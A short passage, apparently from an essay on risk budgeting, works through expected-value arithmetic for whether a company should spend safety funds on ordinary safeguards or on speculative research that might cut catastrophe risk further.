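Without a cap, the company has to compare the two sides by their effects on the risk. Suppose moving the 10 research units to ordinary safeguards would lower the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9%, saving 10 units on average. If the research succeeded, it would lower the chance to 0.2% and save 180. The research is the better use of the money if its chance of success is above 10 ÷ 180, or about 6%. If there is also a 50% chance that a successful result would come too late to use, the required chance of success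 rises to about 11%. Unlike an investor with a true barbell, a company that divides its safety budget this way cannot know its worst case without estimating these numbers.
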